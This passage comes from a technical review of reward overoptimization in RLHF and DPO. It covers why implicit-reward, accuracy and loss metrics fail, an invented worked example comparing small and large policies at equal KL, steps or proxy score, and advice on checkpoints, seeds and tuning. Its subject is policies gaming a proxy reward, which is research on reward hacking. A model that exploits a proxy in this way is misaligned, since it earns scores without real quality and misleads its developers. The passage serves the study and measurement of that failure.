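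The average of the implicit reward, β log(π/π₀), over the policy's own responses is exactly β times the KL divergence from π₀. For two policies with the same β, matching on this average is therefore the same as matching on KL and adds no information about quality.

The implicit reward of the preferred responses in the dataset is no better, because it often falls during training even while the policy improves. Rafailov and colleagues explain that supervised fine-tuning makes the initial policy resemble the source of the preferred responses, so the average of log(π/π₀) over those responses is approximately −KL(π₀‖π), the divergence with the two policies swapped. This average has to fall as the trained policy moves away from the initial one. When the researchers plotted win rates against the square root of this swapped divergence, they saw the same rise and fall.

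Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward, at least has a fixed scale. But Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between accuracy and win rate under DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models classified pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among policies of the same size, accuracy did not predict quality. Two models of different sizes with the same accuracy could therefore be at quite different stages of overoptimization.

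Tang and colleagues found an even sharper difference between policies' ability to classify responses and their ability to write them. Their online policies wrote better responses than their offline ones but classified less than half of the preference pairs correctly, while the offline policies classified 60% to 70% correctly. None of the policies reliably classified pairs of their own responses.

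Shi and colleagues tested larger models, Cohere's Command R with 7B and 35B parameters. A larger gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses did not reliably improve performance, and performance sometimes declined when the gap was very large. This was particularly clear for DPO and IPO after 1,000 steps. The result suggests that the problem also occurs in larger models, although they did not compare the two sizes at equal KL.

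Comparing model sizes by training loss fails for a similar reason. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) explains that a policy can get better at ranking the pairs in the dataset while becoming more likely to write bad responses that the dataset doesn't contain, so its win rate can fall along with its loss. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports that stopping DPO at the lowest evaluation loss selects a suboptimal checkpoint. Comparing two sizes at their lowest evaluation losses would therefore not compare their best checkpoints.

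Researchers could score both policies with an outside reward model, but neither policy was trained to raise that score. Equal scores therefore would not show that the policies had undergone the same amount of optimization.

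## One pair of runs judged three ways, and how to design the comparison

The same two training runs can show a larger policy overoptimizing less than, as much as, or more than a smaller one, depending on which quantity is held equal in the comparison. The example below is invented, so we know exactly what causes each result.

### An invented pair of runs

A small and a large policy train against the same proxy. Their gold gains follow the reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues, d(α − β log d), with α = 1.0 and β = 0.30 for the small policy and α = 0.80 and β = 0.24 for the large one. The ratio α/β is the same, so both peak at d = 10.3, a KL divergence of about 106 nats. The small policy has gained 3.09 there and the large one 2.47.

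Each training step adds 0.05 to the small policy's d and 0.04 to the large policy's. The proxy gain is 1.0d for the small policy and 0.8d for the large one. These straight lines are a simplification. Gao and colleagues saw roughly linear growth at high KL but could not find a formula that fitted the proxy scores well.

| Held equal | Small policy | Large policy | Further below its own peak |
|---|---|---|---|
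| Training steps (300) | d = 15, gold gain 2.81, 9% below peak | d = 12, gold gain 2.44, 1% below peak | Small |
| KL divergence (d = 15) | d = 15, gold gain 2.81, 9% below peak | d = 15, gold gain 2.25, 9% below peak | Neither |
| Proxy gain (12) | d = 12, gold gain 3.05, 1% below peak | d = 15, gold gain 2.25, 9% below peak | Large |

The same two percentages keep appearing because the loss depends only on how far a policy has moved relative to its peak. Let x = d/d*, where d* is the peak distance. Since α/β = 1 + log d*, the gold gain equals βd(1 − log x). Dividing by the peak gain, βd*, gives

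share of peak gain kept = x(1 − log x)

At d = 15, x is 1.45 and a policy keeps 91% of its peak gain. At d = 12, x is 1.16 and it keeps 99%.

### The assumption behind each verdict

The two policies tie at equal KL because they have the same ratio α/β. If the large policy's β were 0.22 instead of 0.24, its peak would move to d = 14.0. At d = 15 it would then be only 0.3% below its peak, and the small policy would look more fragile.

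At equal steps, the result depends on how fast d grows for each policy. If d grew by 0.05 per step for both, they would tie. If it grew by 0.06 per step for the large policy, that policy would reach d = 18 by step 300 and be 23% below its peak. It would look like the one that declines early, as the 8B policy did under the reasoning judge of Raychev and colleagues.

The large policy looks worse at equal proxy gain because its proxy score rises more slowly with d. It gains 12 points only at d = 15, while the small policy does so at d = 12. If the slopes were equal, as they roughly were in Bai and colleagues' results, the two policies would tie here too.

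Matching on total score instead of gain can change the result again. Suppose the large policy's proxy score starts 2.4 points higher. It then needs to gain only 9.6 to reach a total of 12, which it does at d = 12, and the two policies tie. If it started 4 points higher, it would reach the same total at d = 10, almost exactly at its peak.

The comparison also depends on whether harm is measured as the absolute proxy-gold gap or as a share of the proxy gain. At d = 15, the gap is 12.2 for the small policy and 9.7 for the large one, but it is 81% of the proxy gain for both.

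### The question each match answers

Comparing policies at equal KL shows how much harm a given departure from the initial policy does. This is the relevant comparison for a team that limits KL directly and wants to know whether the same limit suits a larger model. In the example, the same limit suits both models, since both policies peak at 106 nats.

Comparing the policies at equal steps shows what an unchanged recipe does at a larger size. A developer who reuses the 300-step recipe will lose less of the possible gain with the large policy. The loss is smaller only because the large policy has moved more slowly, so it isn't evidence that the policy would tolerate more optimization.

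Comparing the policies at equal proxy score shows how far a given score can be trusted. A proxy gain of 12 corresponds to a gold gain of 3.05 for the small policy but only 2.25 for the large one. A developer who sees only the proxy score should therefore discount the large policy's improvement more heavily.

These comparisons don't necessarily show which finished model is better for a user. If the large policy starts with a gold reward 1 point higher than the small policy's, it is ahead in every row of the table, including the one where it has overoptimized more.

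### Each size at its own best checkpoint

Researchers can also compare each policy at the checkpoint with its highest gold reward. In the example, these checkpoints are step 206 for the small policy and step 258 for the large one, with gains of 3.09 and 2.47. This comparison shows how much each policy can gain if developers stop training at the right time, but not how much of that gain it loses if they stop late.

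Raychev and colleagues found a similar reversal when they varied the judge instead of the policy size. A 4B policy trained with their fine-tuned reasoning judge reached a higher peak gold rating than one trained with the off-the-shelf version, but by step 460 it was rated about 40 points lower.

Finding the best checkpoint requires a gold measure, which real training often lacks. For training with rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a substitute measure called the self-internalization gap. They show the policy the grading criteria, sample ten responses to each prompt, and calculate how much less likely the policy is to write those responses without the criteria. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write such responses without being shown the criteria.

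For the 7B and 14B policies, the gap was smallest at the checkpoint with the highest reward from the panel of stronger judges. For the 32B policy, it was smallest 75 steps before that checkpoint. Stopping where the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13% of the best panel reward. The method needs explicit criteria, so it does not transfer directly to an ordinary reward model.

The choice of gold measure can also change which checkpoint ranks best. In another experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on medical questions with a stronger training judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A gold measure that uses the same rubric as the proxy can miss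 these declines at every model size.

Even with a good gold measure, the peak is hard to locate precisely, because the curve is flat there. In the example, both policies are within 1% of their best anywhere between about 79 and 139 nats. Small measurement errors could make their peaks seem far apart.

The highest measured value also tends to be too high, because random error helps determine which checkpoint scores highest. This bias can grow with the number of checkpoints evaluated, so researchers should evaluate the same number for each model size. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and measuring its quality on another also helps.

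Raychev and colleagues report the average of each run's five best checkpoints as well as its peak. An 8B policy trained with a verdict-only 4B judge had a peak of 1,736 and an average of 1,645, a gap of 91 points. For a 4B policy trained with a reasoning 14B judge, the gap was only 14 points. Comparing peaks instead of averages would therefore have shifted the result 77 points in the first policy's favor.

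### What to record

A study of policy size should record the step count, KL divergence, proxy score and gold reward at every checkpoint. Researchers can then use the same runs to compare policies at equal KL divergence, equal training steps or equal proxy score.

Some studies already record several of these quantities together. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measured the gold win rate, the KL divergence and the proxy's accuracy every 50 steps, defining accuracy as how often the proxy and gold models agreed on pairs of responses from the current policy. Falling accuracy suggests that the policy is producing responses that the proxy scores less reliably. Tang and colleagues saw such a fall during online training.

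Checkpoints rarely fall exactly at the value researchers want to match. Suppose they save the large policy every 50 steps and want its gold reward at d = 15. The nearest checkpoints are at d = 14 and d = 16, where gold reward is 6% and 13% below its peak. Using either one would distort the comparison, but interpolating between them gives an estimate of 9.4% below the peak, close to the true 9.0%.

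The runs must also be long enough to overlap. In the example, the large policy reaches d = 15 only at step 375, so a 300-step run could not provide the equal-KL or equal-gain comparisons in the table. Extrapolating the fitted curve would be risky, because the comparison is meant to measure the later decline.

Plotting whole curves avoids choosing a single matched value in advance. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), which compares two training algorithms, plots reward during training and also against the final KL divergence. A study of policy size could plot gold reward in both of these ways and also against proxy score. It should report each policy's peak gain and the range of KL over which its gold reward stays close to that peak.

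A study that reports KL needs to state the estimator, the number of prompts and responses, whether the figure is per token or per response, and the mean response length at each checkpoint, since length can change a great deal. Under Mahmoud and colleagues' weaker judge, the average medical answer became 4.1 times as long during training.

Researchers should also keep the raw KL values, not just smoothed ones like some of those from Raychev and colleagues. For best-of-n sampling, they should state whether the KL comes from the usual formula, which gives only an upper bound, or from an estimator such as the one Beirami and colleagues propose.

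### Tuning each size equally

To cover both practical questions, a size comparison needs two sets of runs, one that applies the small policy's settings unchanged at the larger size and one that tunes the settings separately for each size. If the large policy declines early only with the unchanged settings, those settings caused the early decline.

The best learning rate does not always fall as models grow. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), the best DPO rate by overall benchmark score doubled from 2 × 10⁻⁶ for a 1B Llama model to 4 × 10⁻⁶ for a 3B one. The small Qwen3 models showed a similar rise. The researchers also tested an 8B Llama model, but it came from a different release, so they did not fit a trend.

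The best learning rate differed between two of the study's narrower scores at every Llama size, so the choice of tuning measure is part of the design. Tuning on the proxy score could favor the settings that exploit it most. Tuning on a gold measure with separate validation prompts would be safer, as long as researchers use the same measure at each size.

Equal search effort matters because a policy tuned with more attempts is more likely to end up with good settings. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) used the same five learning rates, from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, for every model. This is a simple way to equalize effort, but the spacing of the values also matters. Both of the best Llama rates fall between the two lowest of these values, 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, so such a search might have missed the difference between the sizes. If the best rate is at either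 end of the list, the search should continue beyond it.

Tang and colleagues searched less evenly when they compared online and offline training. They pooled offline runs with several learning rates, coefficients and training lengths, but used one fixed configuration for online training. The extra attempts gave the offline method an advantage, which makes its lower peak more convincing. A higher offline peak would have been much harder to interpret, because the extra attempts could have produced it.

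The KL coefficient needs a sweep as well. In *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024), several offline loss functions performed best at the same KL, but each needed a different coefficient to reach it. A comparison at one shared coefficient would have measured some of them below that KL and others above it.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives coefficients of 0.1 for a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model and 0.01 for a 3B one. But the paper describes a sweep only for the smaller model, so the tenfold difference may not be due to model size.

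Sweeping the coefficient also gives more points for the reward curve. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) used such a sweep to map the trade-off between reward and KL for each training method. Researchers studying policy size can plot the checkpoints from all coefficients together. In Gao and colleagues' runs, checkpoints from different coefficients fell on one gold curve. If they don't in a new study, the researchers should compare the sizes separately at each coefficient.

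### Repeated runs and the reward model

Distinguishing an effect of model size from chance requires several runs with different random seeds. Çağatan and Akgün had also hoped to use Anthropic's dialogue data, but left it out because they could not reproduce the standard DPO results and saw large differences between runs.

Showing each seed is better than showing only the average. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) plots reward against KL with a separate point for each of three seeds per method and larger markers for the means. Averaging gold curves step by step can mislead if some seeds move faster than others, because their peaks fall at different steps and the averaged curve looks lower and flatter than any individual run. Finding each seed's matched value or peak before averaging avoids this.

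Repeating runs does not remove the error in evaluating each run. Even with the 2,048 prompts that Tang and colleagues used, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, which could easily hide a small decline just past the peak. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint helps because some of the error cancels out when checkpoints are compared.

The reward model should vary separately from the policy. The smallest complete design has two policy sizes and two reward-model sizes, in all four combinations.

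Few developers would pair a small policy with a large reward model, so that combination is the easiest to leave out. But without it, researchers cannot tell whether a better reward model helps a large policy more than a small one.

Both reward models should learn from the same comparisons, since Aouad and colleagues showed that the amount of preference data limits the possible gain. Those comparisons should include responses from both policies, so that neither policy's responses are less well represented in the training data. With three seeds per combination, the design takes 12 runs after tuning, or 36 with three KL coefficients. A team that cannot do that many runs could use one seed for the coefficient sweep and run the extra seeds only for the settings it selects.
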